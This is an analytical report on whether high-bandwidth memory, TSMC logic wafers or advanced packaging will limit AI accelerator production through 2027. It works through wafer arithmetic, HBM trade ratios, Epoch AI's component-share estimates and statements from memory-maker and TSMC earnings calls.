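# Memory and fab capacity as a limit on AI compute supply through 2027

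## Why AI chips depend on memory factories

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and it carries its own working memory. This memory is a special form of DRAM, the memory used in PCs, phones and servers. It is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its chips are stacked on top of one another right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Their factories take years to build. Epoch AI, a research group, dates the present HBM bottleneck to 2025 and expects it to continue through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Any estimate of how many accelerators the world can build in that time therefore has to start with the output of memory factories.

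### The parts of an accelerator

The logic die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a larger disc, does the computing. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the logic dies used in accelerators. The HBM stacks sit next to the logic die, and both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC also assembles these parts, using a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough wires into the space. This kind of assembly is known as advanced packaging, and it was itself the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

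Most of the silicon in the finished package is memory. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of a conference talk, reports Micron's figure of more than 12,000 square millimetres of silicon for a typical GPU, counting the base dies and eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production. With twelve memory dies in each stack, the memory can cover over eight times the area of the GPU die. Memory is also the largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from roughly half of the component cost of leading US-designed AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The amount of HBM per chip has grown too, from 141 gigabytes (GB) in Nvidia's H200 to 288 GB in the later B300.

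The bottom layer of each stack is a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the processor and the memory above. Eight or twelve DRAM dies sit on top of it. Metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry power and signals vertically through every die except the top one, which doesn't need them. Tiny bumps join each die to the next. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in its own 4-nanometre process, so a memory maker may need logic manufacturing too.

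The high bandwidth comes mostly from the number of data connections. A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each one. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has about 1,000 connections per stack, and HBM4 has about 2,000. 박 gives a top speed of 9.6 gigabits a second per connection for HBM3E. Samsung's HBM4 runs stably at 11.7 and can reach 13. At 9.6 gigabits a second per connection, an HBM3E stack delivers about 1.2 terabytes (TB) a second, while an HBM4 stack at 11.7 delivers about 3.0. Each connection is only 22% faster in HBM4, so most of the increase comes from doubling their number.

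Because there are so many wires between the memory and the logic die, they have to be short. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that the memory stacks must therefore stand directly against the edge of the logic die, and that only two of its four edges are free because the other two carry connections out of the package. Adding capacity therefore means adding layers, but a stack also has to match the logic die in height. Twelve layers came close to the old standard height of 720 micrometres, and the industry's standards body has since raised the limit to 775, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. Makers can also grind each die thinner to fit more layers, but thinner dies warp and break more often.

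Each layer added to a memory stack is another chance for the stack to fail. If each bond succeeds with probability *y* and a stack needs *n* bonds, the share of good stacks is *y* to the power *n*. Patel and colleagues use 99% per bond as an illustration, which gives 92% good stacks with eight DRAM layers and 89% with twelve (they print 87%, slightly below the formula's result). If the yield per bond were 98%, also an illustrative figure, the twelve-layer share would fall to 78%. Real stacks do worse than the formula because slight unevenness that a few layers can tolerate becomes a defect higher up. Patel and colleagues think the larger problem is making the HBM dies themselves, whose vias have to deliver enough power all the way up the stack.

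### Why a model needs both capacity and bandwidth

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Throughout, HBM holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so the model doesn't have to compute them again. To produce each token, the GPU reads the weights and the entire cache from HBM, because it has to compare the new token with everything before it. It then does the computation and adds an entry for the new token to the cache. According to Patel and colleagues, this process involves so little arithmetic per byte read that in most such work the logic die has to wait for data from memory.

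Suppose a model's weights fill 60 GB and one user's cache fills 4 GB. Patel and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 with 80 GB of HBM at 3 TB a second, and the later GB200 with 192 GB at 8 TB a second. Reading the 64 GB for each token takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the GB200 8 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H100 to about 47 tokens a second and the GB200 to 125, however fast the logic die is.

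Memory capacity matters when the chip serves several users together. The chip can read the weights once to produce the next token for every user, but each user needs a separate cache. After loading the weights, the H100 has 20 GB left, enough for five caches, while the GB200 has 132 GB, enough for 33. With its memory full, the H100 reads 80 GB in 27 milliseconds and produces five tokens, or about 190 a second. The GB200 reads 192 GB in 24 milliseconds and produces 33, or about 1,400 a second. Bandwidth rose 2.7 times and capacity 2.4 times, but maximum output rose more than sevenfold. Real systems produce less than this maximum, and a large enough group of users will eventually strain the logic die as well. Still, the example shows why designers keep adding memory to each new chip.

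Demand for HBM shows little sign of being satisfied. Patel and colleagues observe that developers use each increase in HBM for larger models and longer conversations, so memory soon runs short again. According to Micron's conference talk, accelerators' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grows less than twofold. The talk was partly a sales pitch, since Micron sells memory.

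### How makers produce and count DRAM

DRAM begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Tools deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another until the disc holds hundreds of identical dies or more, which the maker tests and saws apart. The yield is the share that work. For supply, the figure to watch is bits per wafer: dies per wafer, times bits per die, times yield. Take an illustrative wafer of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current servers and PCs, with 1,600 dies of 16 gigabits each and a yield of 90%. It gives 1,440 good dies. Eight bits make a byte, so each die holds 2 GB and the wafer 2,880 GB. (The conversion is worth keeping in mind, because makers describe dies in gigabits and accelerators in gigabytes.)

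A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Recent DRAM nodes include 1-beta and 1-gamma, which Korean makers write as 1b and 1c. 박 explains that a finer node stores more data in the same area and helps reduce power consumption, but a new process has lower yields than an established one. Samsung accepted that risk and built HBM4 on 1c, while its rivals' first HBM4 used 1b.

An HBM wafer is made like any other DRAM wafer and then goes through additional steps. Tools etch the vias and fill them with metal, grind the back of the wafer until the vias show, and place bumps on both sides. Converting capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM mainly means adding the tools for these steps. The factory processes no more wafers than before, and it gets fewer bits from each, partly because the vias take up room on the die. Micron says HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same number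 of bits.

Chipmakers measure the capacity of a fab, or chip factory, in wafers per month. OpenAI reportedly secured supply agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers a month. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this equals roughly 40% of global DRAM output. That implies a world total of about 2.25 million wafers a month, which is only a rough estimate because the percentage is rounded.

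Cleanroom space, the dust-controlled floor where the tools stand, limits how many wafers a memory maker can produce. A maker with a full cleanroom can replace old tools or move to another process node, but it needs more floor space to make substantially more wafers. CSIS estimates that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start operating.

### The three makers and their shares

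Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each maker's share of HBM revenue up to the second quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports third-quarter figures for all DRAM, including HBM, from the market researcher TrendForce.

| Maker | HBM revenue, Q2 2026, from Counterpoint Research | All DRAM revenue, Q3 2026, from Evertiq |
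| --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 18% | 20.6% |
| All others | none listed | 12.9% |

The HBM column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Most of the "others" in DRAM is CXMT, a Chinese maker that had 9% of third-quarter revenue by Counterpoint's count (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

The table makes the current leader in HBM look clearer than it is. A year earlier SK hynix had a 64% share and Samsung 15%, and the gap has kept narrowing. In *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 권 (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein's growth rates for the quarter, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix, imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, at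 about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint put them 17 percentage points apart. The two series evidently measure different things, so combining them would not give a reliable trend.

Samsung said on its October earnings call that its share of HBM appears to have caught up with its share of DRAM, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*. That would put its HBM share at about 38%. How makers rank by HBM share hardly matters for an estimate of total accelerators, except where one maker gets more bits from a wafer than another.

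A more serious problem is that these shares measure revenue, while accelerators need bits. DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce. Counterpoint found that bit shipments rose only about 4%, according to 박, so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices.

### Micron's three limits

In June 2026 Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, explained why memory supply cannot simply follow demand. According to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, he cited "node migration yielding less, HBM soaking up more wafers", and the need for greenfield fabs to process any additional wafers. A greenfield fab is a newly built plant, rather than new tools in an existing building. "Yielding less" here means that a maker gains fewer extra bits by changing node, not that a smaller share of dies work.

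Memory makers have three ways to get more memory, and each is limited. They can raise the bits per wafer by moving to a newer node, but that gain is shrinking. They can shift more wafers to HBM, but they lose roughly three bits of DDR5 for every bit of HBM they gain. They can also process more wafers, but they have to construct a building first.

Micron benefits from these limits. Murphy was answering a question about share buybacks, and offered the three limits as grounds for expecting the company's strong performance to last. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, Micron had already credited its better results partly to "structural supply constraints". One quarter later its revenue reached $41.5 billion with a gross margin of 84.9%, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). During the glut of 2023, the company had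 sold memory at a loss.

The explanation could still be right, and outsiders can at least partly check the physical facts behind it (die areas, bits per wafer, construction sites). Claims about how long the shortage will last deserve more suspicion, because a company signing multi-year supply contracts benefits if its customers expect a long shortage.

### The estimate

The wafer arithmetic and the contents of an accelerator combine into one formula:

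**accelerators per year = HBM wafers per year × HBM bits per wafer × assembly yield ÷ HBM bits per accelerator**

Bits per wafer includes only bits on working dies. Assembly yield is the share of those bits that end up in a working accelerator after stacking and packaging. An estimator who keeps the two separate won't subtract the same loss twice.

As an illustration, if factories made 300,000 HBM wafers a month, with 1,200 GB per wafer and an assembly yield of 80%, a year's 3.6 million wafers would put 3.46 billion GB into finished accelerators. That is enough for 12 million chips with the B300's actual 288 GB, or 24.5 million with the H200's 141 GB. A forecast of accelerator numbers that leaves out the memory per chip can therefore be off by a factor of two even if its estimate of factory output is right. The illustrative values are also consistent with Micron's ratio, since each HBM wafer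 delivers 960 GB after assembly losses, a third of the 2,880 GB from the illustrative DDR5 wafer.

The formula gives an upper limit, and each term needs its own evidence. Comparing memory with logic dies and packaging shows whether memory is what limits the total. The number of wafers HBM needs comes from the trade ratio, which is the number of bits of DDR5 that could have been made from the wafers behind one bit of HBM. Growth in bits per wafer can be estimated from recent nodes, and the wafers that new fabs can add by the end of 2027 can be estimated from construction and equipment schedules. The last two terms, bits per accelerator and assembly yield, come from product specifications and production yields. They allow a conversion into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. The result then needs to be corrected using evidence on prices, contracts and redesigned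 chips, since buyers and makers both react to a shortage. The margin of error comes from the accuracy of earlier memory forecasts.

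## How to tell which component limits AI chip output

A formula based on memory supply gives the right number of accelerators only if memory runs out first. Every accelerator also needs logic dies and advanced packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Maximum output is therefore the smallest of three numbers: how many accelerators the supplies of logic wafers, packaging and HBM would each allow.

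Suppose logic wafers would allow 14 million accelerators a year, packaging 12 million and HBM 10 million. The industry can then build 10 million. Increasing HBM supply by 1% would allow another 100,000 accelerators, while increasing packaging capacity by 1% would allow no more. Once HBM supply has grown by 20%, packaging becomes the limit. An estimator therefore needs to know which component is scarcest and how far it lags behind the next scarcest.

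Nobody publishes these three numbers. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of world supply that four US chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The four are Nvidia and AMD, along with Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres.

### How Epoch AI counts components

Companies report revenue for a whole business segment, so Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold from revenue, estimated selling prices and an assumed product mix. It then adds chips that used components but produced no revenue. For example, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of its H20 accelerators after the US restricted their export in April 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to build, the write-off covers 600,000–700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which is a useful check on the cost estimates.

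The next step converts chips into components. For each type of chip, the formulas are:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of logic dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package takes its logic dies and memory with it.

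An order of one million accelerators, each with 288 GB of HBM, would need about 50,000 logic wafers, 70,000 packaging wafers and $3.6 billion of HBM. The illustrative assumptions are that a logic wafer holds dies for 30 accelerators with a yield of 70%, a packaging wafer holds 15 packages with a yield of 95%, and HBM costs $12 per GB. An early version of Epoch AI's study put the supply available for 2025's chips at 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 packaging wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. The order would take about 12% of the packaging and 12% of the HBM, but only 1.5% of the logic wafers, because the market for advanced logic is much larger.

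Timing complicates the comparison because a chip sold in March contains parts made months earlier. In the early version of its method, Epoch AI placed logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about 8 weeks before, with the HBM already on hand. So for chips sold in 2025, it counted logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025 and HBM from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. Its later, fuller method dates a logic wafer from completion and uses a ten-week lag.

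Finally, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input, such as a yield or a wafer price, a range of possible values. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with new values drawn from these ranges, and reports the interval that contains 90% of the results. The interval accounts for uncertainty within the chosen ranges, but an error in a range affects every run.

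According to the early version, the four designers used over 90% of packaging capacity and of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The later method gives about 90% of HBM, 87% of packaging and 10% of logic. Both logic figures imply that the designers used around 400,000 wafers. The percentage fell mostly because the later method divides by a larger supply, about 3.8 million wafers for calendar 2025.

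Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's too. The market researcher TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM spending at 68%, while Epoch AI put it at 69%. The agreement on packaging is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI checks some of its packaging shares against SemiWiki, an industry website that also supplied some of Epoch AI's capacity figures.

### Why a share near 90% doesn't prove scarcity

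AI chip designers buy nearly all HBM because hardly anyone else has a use for it. They would do so even in a glut, so their large share of purchases doesn't show that HBM is scarce.

Epoch AI measures the four designers' shares of packaging and HBM supply differently. For packaging, it divides by capacity, the number of wafers TSMC's lines could process, so an idle line lowers the share. For HBM, it divides by the value of the HBM market, which it derives from memory makers' revenue. Idle HBM lines earn no revenue, so the calculation leaves them out. If a third of the world's HBM lines had stood idle in 2025, the four designers' share could still have been 90%.

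The four designers' share of HBM spending rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 without a surge in US demand. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the market and for unattributed purchases, the four spent only about $0.7 billion more, while everyone else spent about $1.7 billion less. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM in December, before US export controls took effect, and then largely left the market. Their exit raised the US share and, if anything, left more memory for US buyers.

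A component can be scarce even if AI chips use only a small share of its supply. Makers of phone, PC and networking chips use most of the advanced logic that AI designers don't. In October 2025, TSMC's management described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as tight, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

### From packaging to memory

The case that packaging was once the limit is stronger because it relies on a comparison with capacity. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry analysts' estimates for the end of each year.

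| Year end | Packaging wafers per month | Growth of the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

TSMC's packaging capacity more than doubled in 2024, yet the four designers used 98% of it in the fourth quarter and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could fill it, so their use fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Packaging was no longer the limit, or they would have filled the new lines as quickly as TSMC opened them.

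HBM sales, by contrast, rose from about $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth, and the four designers' share rose to 97%. That share is uncertain because Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's unfinished year-end stock to a single quarter. But SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and Nvidia's move to the B300 had doubled the memory in its main product, so memory was very probably the tighter limit by late 2025.

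Packaging was nearly as tight a limit, however. With 84% of packaging capacity in use, the designers could have built at most 19% more accelerators of the same kind before packaging ran out. Designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, may have used some of the remaining 16%, which would make the true margin smaller. Some of the spare capacity was also of the wrong type. In mid-2025 stocks built up in CoWoS-S, the older form of TSMC's packaging, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, remained tight.

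### Stronger evidence of a shortage

Sold-out order books are one imperfect sign that a component is limiting output. All three HBM makers were effectively sold out in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Such offers are better evidence than a seller's announcement, but customers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need. TSMC now sends its own staff to check construction and power supply at US data centres, its managers said in the October 2026 call transcribed by 张 in *台积电法说会*. These checks guard against orders for chips that data centres could not install or power.

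Prices help identify the limiting component when they rise much faster than output. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue grew faster than bit shipments, which implies that the average price per bit rose about 20%. This figure covers all DRAM, and HBM prices are set in separate contracts, but a shortage of one kind of memory puts pressure on the other.

Stocks of unused components can also help show which one is the limit. If HBM is short, logic dies should pile up, and vice versa. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI's middle assumptions are that about three-quarters of this was for data-centre GPUs and that half of that portion was HBM. This implies roughly $1.4 billion of HBM, less than two weeks of worldwide HBM sales at the time. A company might hold that much of a scarce part to keep its packaging lines running. A stock several times larger would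 suggest that something other than HBM had become the limit.

The most direct test is how many more accelerators could be made with one more unit of each input. Outsiders can't run this test, but TSMC's packaging expansion in 2025 came close, and chip designers left part of the new capacity unused. Huawei is a rougher example for memory. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Export controls also limit Huawei in other ways, so memory explains only part of the gap.

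### What component costs add

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed near 13–14%. If only the memory cost is uncertain, memory's share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every cost is off in the direction that widens these ranges most, they become 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. Memory's share probably rose, but the size of the increase is less certain.

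A cheap component can limit chip output as much as an expensive one, so the most expensive component isn't necessarily the scarcest. In 2024, memory accounted for 55% of component spending and packaging for about 18%, yet packaging was the limit by the end of the year.

Spending on a component also rises when designers use more of it. If memory makes up 52% of a chip's cost and the designer doubles the amount, its share rises to 68% even if no prices change. Nvidia roughly doubled the memory per chip between the H200 and the B300, which could explain the whole increase in memory's cost share without any scarcity. Cost shares are more useful for predicting how a designer will respond to higher prices, which matters for logic wafers.

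### How tight TSMC was in late 2026

Epoch AI's component shares end with 2025. For 2026, the best evidence comes from company results, which include more recent figures but less detail.

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators use, brought in 33% of wafer revenue, and the older 5-nanometre family brought in 28%. A quarter earlier, those shares were 30% and 33%, and total revenue was $40.2 billion, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue grew about 28%, while 5-nanometre revenue fell about 1%. Higher prices may account for some of the growth, but TSMC has also been converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, and the increase came before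 any of its new 3-nanometre fabs opened.

Demand is growing too. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). His descriptions of the gap have varied. In June he called supply "a little bit tight" and added, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). Six weeks later he said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026).

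TSMC, like memory makers, has a reason to emphasise scarcity. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) found that supply-chain sources took the October call as a display of bargaining power. TSMC's construction plans are more convincing evidence of scarcity than its statements. The company normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips. Its capital budget for 2026 is a record $60–64 billion.

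Packaging is harder to judge because TSMC gave no figure for how full its packaging lines were. In July, it planned to spend 10–20% of that budget, or about $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The forecast end-2026 rate of about 100,000 wafers a month would equal 1.2 million wafers over a full year. With the illustrative 15 packages per wafer and 95% yield, that would be enough for about 17 million accelerators. Larger packages would reduce the number, since fewer fit on each wafer. Packaging growth has slowed every year since 2024, so the slack of 2025 may not have lasted.

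Nvidia's results show how much the whole supply chain can still grow. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 20% from the previous quarter and about double that of a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin, the platform built around the new accelerators, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the company expects nearly $130 billion in the next quarter. A component shortage may have slowed this growth, but it evidently hasn't stopped it.

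Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, but that sum doesn't separate memory from wafers or packaging, so it doesn't show which is scarce. Shilov also reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the coming fiscal year, which would fit a shortage of any of the three.

### Outbidding phone makers for logic wafers

Epoch AI considers logic the softer limit because AI designers can take wafers from other buyers. They can afford to pay more for them. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so its production costs are about a quarter of revenue. If logic is around 13% of Nvidia's component costs, as it is for the four designers together, logic wafers cost it at most about 3% of revenue. Doubling wafer prices would then lower its gross margin by about three percentage points. By comparison, if the processor in a $300 phone cost $40 (illustrative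 figures), doubling that cost would take another 13% of the phone's price from its maker.

Other customers also used many wafers that AI chip designers could have bid for. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. The memory shortage may make it easier to outbid phone makers. TSMC attributed weak demand for consumer products partly to rising component prices, and memory is one of the components that has become more expensive. If phone makers build fewer phones because of memory prices, they need fewer logic wafers, which leaves more for other customers. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20%. However, smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, so phone makers are still competing for wafers.

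AI chip designers have less room to outbid other buyers for wafers as they move to the same node. In 2025 they used roughly 400,000 logic wafers, about a tenth of combined 3- and 5-nanometre output. World output of 3-nanometre wafers alone was about 1.4 million, so making all their chips on that node would have taken more than a quarter of it, and making twice as many would have taken more than half. These shares ignore the extra circuits that a finer process fits on each wafer.

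Beyond some point, AI chip designers mostly bid against each other for wafers. They also compete with makers of networking chips and of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers, and TSMC reports that AI agents are raising demand for CPUs too. At that point, higher bids change who gets the wafers without adding to the AI industry's total. A designer with money can't easily switch to a node with spare capacity, because engineers design a chip for a particular process and TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead.

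Phone makers could free some 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips by moving their best processors to 2-nanometre wafers. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. The number of 3-nanometre wafers freed depends on whether phone makers move and how many AI chip designers also want the newer process.

### When the new logic fabs will help

TSMC's October schedule has four new 3-nanometre fabs:

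| Fab | Planned start of mass production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, United States | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

The Arizona date has moved forward slightly. In April 2026 TSMC had promised only the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan.

If accelerators reach customers 16 weeks after their wafers enter processing, as in Epoch AI's early version, wafers started in Arizona between July and September 2027 would be delivered as finished accelerators between late October 2027 and January 2028. New fabs also start with small volumes, so Arizona will add little to the 2027 total, and the fabs due in 2028 will add nothing. The first Tainan fab can contribute in the second half of 2027. Until then, extra 3-nanometre wafers have to come from converted tools, better productivity in existing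 fabs, or capacity that other customers give up.

### Logic or memory in 2027

Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. The main dissent comes from TSMC, whose management in January 2026 described the company's own wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But management was comparing wafers with electrical power, not memory, so HBM could easily still be scarcer than wafers.

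Memory is the more likely limit for 2027 as a whole. The HBM makers had sold out and buyers were offering to finance their production lines, while TSMC was still finding more 3-nanometre output inside existing fabs and had a new fab due in the first half of 2027. But the margin may be thin, and logic is most likely to become the tighter limit in that first half, when Rubin production is growing and the Tainan fab has yet to add output. Growing HBM stocks at Nvidia or unsold output at HBM makers would be good evidence of that shift.

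The limit can also differ between companies. Nvidia's share of HBM spending rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and its purchases accounted for about $16 billion of the market's $17 billion growth. A chip designer that failed to reserve memory could run short of it even in a year when logic wafers limited global AI chip output.

AI designers can outbid phone and PC makers for DRAM wafers too, because memory makers can convert lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Memory supply is harder to expand this way, since a converted line needs extra tools and produces fewer bits.

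## How many DRAM wafers high-bandwidth memory uses

A DRAM wafer used for HBM provides roughly a third as many bits as one used for DDR5. If the fraction is a quarter instead, the same number of wafers provides enough memory for 25% fewer accelerators.

The trade ratio expresses this gap exactly:

**trade ratio = DDR5 bits per wafer ÷ HBM bits per wafer**

In the illustrative example, a DDR5 wafer holds 2,880 GB and an HBM wafer holds 960 GB, a ratio of 3. Both wafers should come from the same node, because otherwise the ratio also includes the difference between an older process and a newer one. In March 2024, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, estimated that HBM3E takes three times as many wafers as DDR5 made with the same process for the same capacity, according to DIGITIMES.

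Estimates of HBM output can count bits in working dies or in finished stacks. Micron's threefold figure seems to be based on finished stacks, because its Hot Chips talk attributed the overhead to design, advanced packaging and manufacturing complexity together, as ServeTheHome noted. Dividing DDR5 output by 3 and then subtracting a percentage for failed stacks therefore probably counts the same loss twice.

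### What Micron and others report

Most public figures for the ratio come from Micron, which sells memory. The company repeated its figure of about 3 for HBM3E in June 2024, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from December 2025, give a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and add that the ratio only increases with later generations. By May 2026, Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, was putting the ratio at "more than three", according to Otto (2026) in *Micron*.

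TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Sumit Sadana, another Micron executive, told investors in August 2026 that making 100 bits of HBM3E displaces about 300 bits of DDR supply. He said the ratio would worsen to nearly 4 to 1 as the company moved through HBM4 to its successor, HBM4E. Later that month, at the Hot Chips conference, the Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni put the overhead at roughly three times. Asked whether newer parts narrow the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

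These statements are consistent if the ratio is 3 for HBM3E, between 3 and 4 for HBM4, and close to 4 for HBM4E. But the "nearly 4" could also reflect a comparison between chips made on different nodes. Micron makes HBM4 on 1-beta, while it expected the newer 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. If a 1-gamma wafer holds 25% more bits than a 1-beta wafer, and HBM4's ratio against 1-beta DDR5 is 3.2 (both figures are illustrative), its ratio against 1-gamma DDR5 is 4.0. HBM4E will use 1-gamma, which should remove most of this difference. It is unclear which comparison Sadana had in mind.

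Most other estimates fall in the same range. *Total Recall*, a broker's report on memory (Naji and Bilbao, 2026), uses a ratio of 3. TrendForce told a Seoul audience in November that HBM needs three to four times the wafers of ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). Neither source explains how it got its figure, so both may be repeating Micron's. Calculating the ratio from its causes is a better check.

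### Why HBM dies are larger

DRAM cells sit in banks, blocks that the chip can read independently. A DDR5 die has 32 banks, an HBM3E die 128 and an HBM4 die 256. HBM gets its bandwidth by running many banks at once. A single HBM3E die can supply 256 GB a second, while a DDR5 die supplies about 8. Each bank needs data paths and power, and the die needs vias to connect it to its neighbours, all of which take up area that stores no data.

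Patel and colleagues report a measured density of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's DDR4, the generation before DDR5, made on a node called 1z, and 0.16 for its HBM3. The HBM therefore needed 1.85 times the area for the same bits. They attribute the difference to the vias, though Micron's longer list of causes seems more plausible for recent parts. In HBM3E, SK hynix fitted almost six times as many power vias while reducing the area of the surrounding circuits, so more vias don't have to mean a proportionally larger die.

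If the same density gap held between HBM3E and DDR5, larger dies would account for a factor of 1.85. Lower yields would have to contribute another factor of 1.62 to reach a total factor of 3. With an illustrative DDR5 yield of 90%, only about 56% of the memory on an HBM wafer would then end up in finished stacks. If 89% of stacks worked, the die yield would have to be about 63%. That is low for DRAM, though Patel and colleagues describe every maker's HBM yields as well below those of its ordinary memory. Part of the 1.62 may be extra die area, since the densities come from older products with fewer banks.

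The 12,000 square millimetres of silicon in Micron's typical GPU package also give a rough estimate of HBM4 capacity per wafer. About 90% of that silicon is memory, in eight twelve-layer stacks with a total of 96 DRAM dies and 8 base dies. If all 104 dies are the same size, each covers about 104 square millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 610 whole dies. The package holds 288 GB, or 3 GB per DRAM die, so a wafer would hold about 1,830 GB if every die worked.

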